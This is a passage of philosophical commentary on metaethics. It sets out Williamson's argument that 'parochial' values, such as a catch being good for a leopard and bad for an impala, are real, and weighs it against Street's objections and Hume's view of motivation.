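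Some realists use a less strict definition, which requires only that value doesn't depend on what people believe or judge. On this definition, a pain can be objectively bad partly because the person in pain dislikes how it feels. Much of the disagreement about whether value is in the world or in the agent is over which kind of dependence matters, dependence on beliefs and judgments or dependence on likes and dislikes.

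Williamson argues that some values meet even Street's definition. When a leopard chases an impala, a catch would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala. If each animal judges the outcome accordingly, both are right, and they don't really disagree. Whether something nourishes or poisons an animal does not depend on anyone's mind. Williamson calls such values parochial, because they matter only to some creatures, but he thinks they are as real as any other properties.

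Street objects to a related view, on which our attitudes determine which natural property we use the word "good" for. She says that creatures with other attitudes would use it for another property, so the two groups would be talking past each other and neither would be mistaken. Williamson replies that the same is true of "water". People on a distant planet might use that word for a different clear liquid, but this doesn't make it a matter of opinion that our water is H₂O.

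He seems right that facts about nourishment are in the world, just as distances from a particular place are. The argument is less effective for a realist who thinks that cruelty is bad from everyone's point of view. Williamson suggests that people might reach such universal values by gradually correcting their local biases, as physicists did in searching for universal laws. But physicists could check their theories against observations, while people, if Street is right about reflection, can check their values only against other values they hold.

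Parochial values don't undermine Hume's claim about motivation either. It is a fact that eating the impala would nourish the leopard, and in the relevant sense this fact makes the meal good for the leopard. The impala could know this fact as well as the leopard does, but it would still run away.
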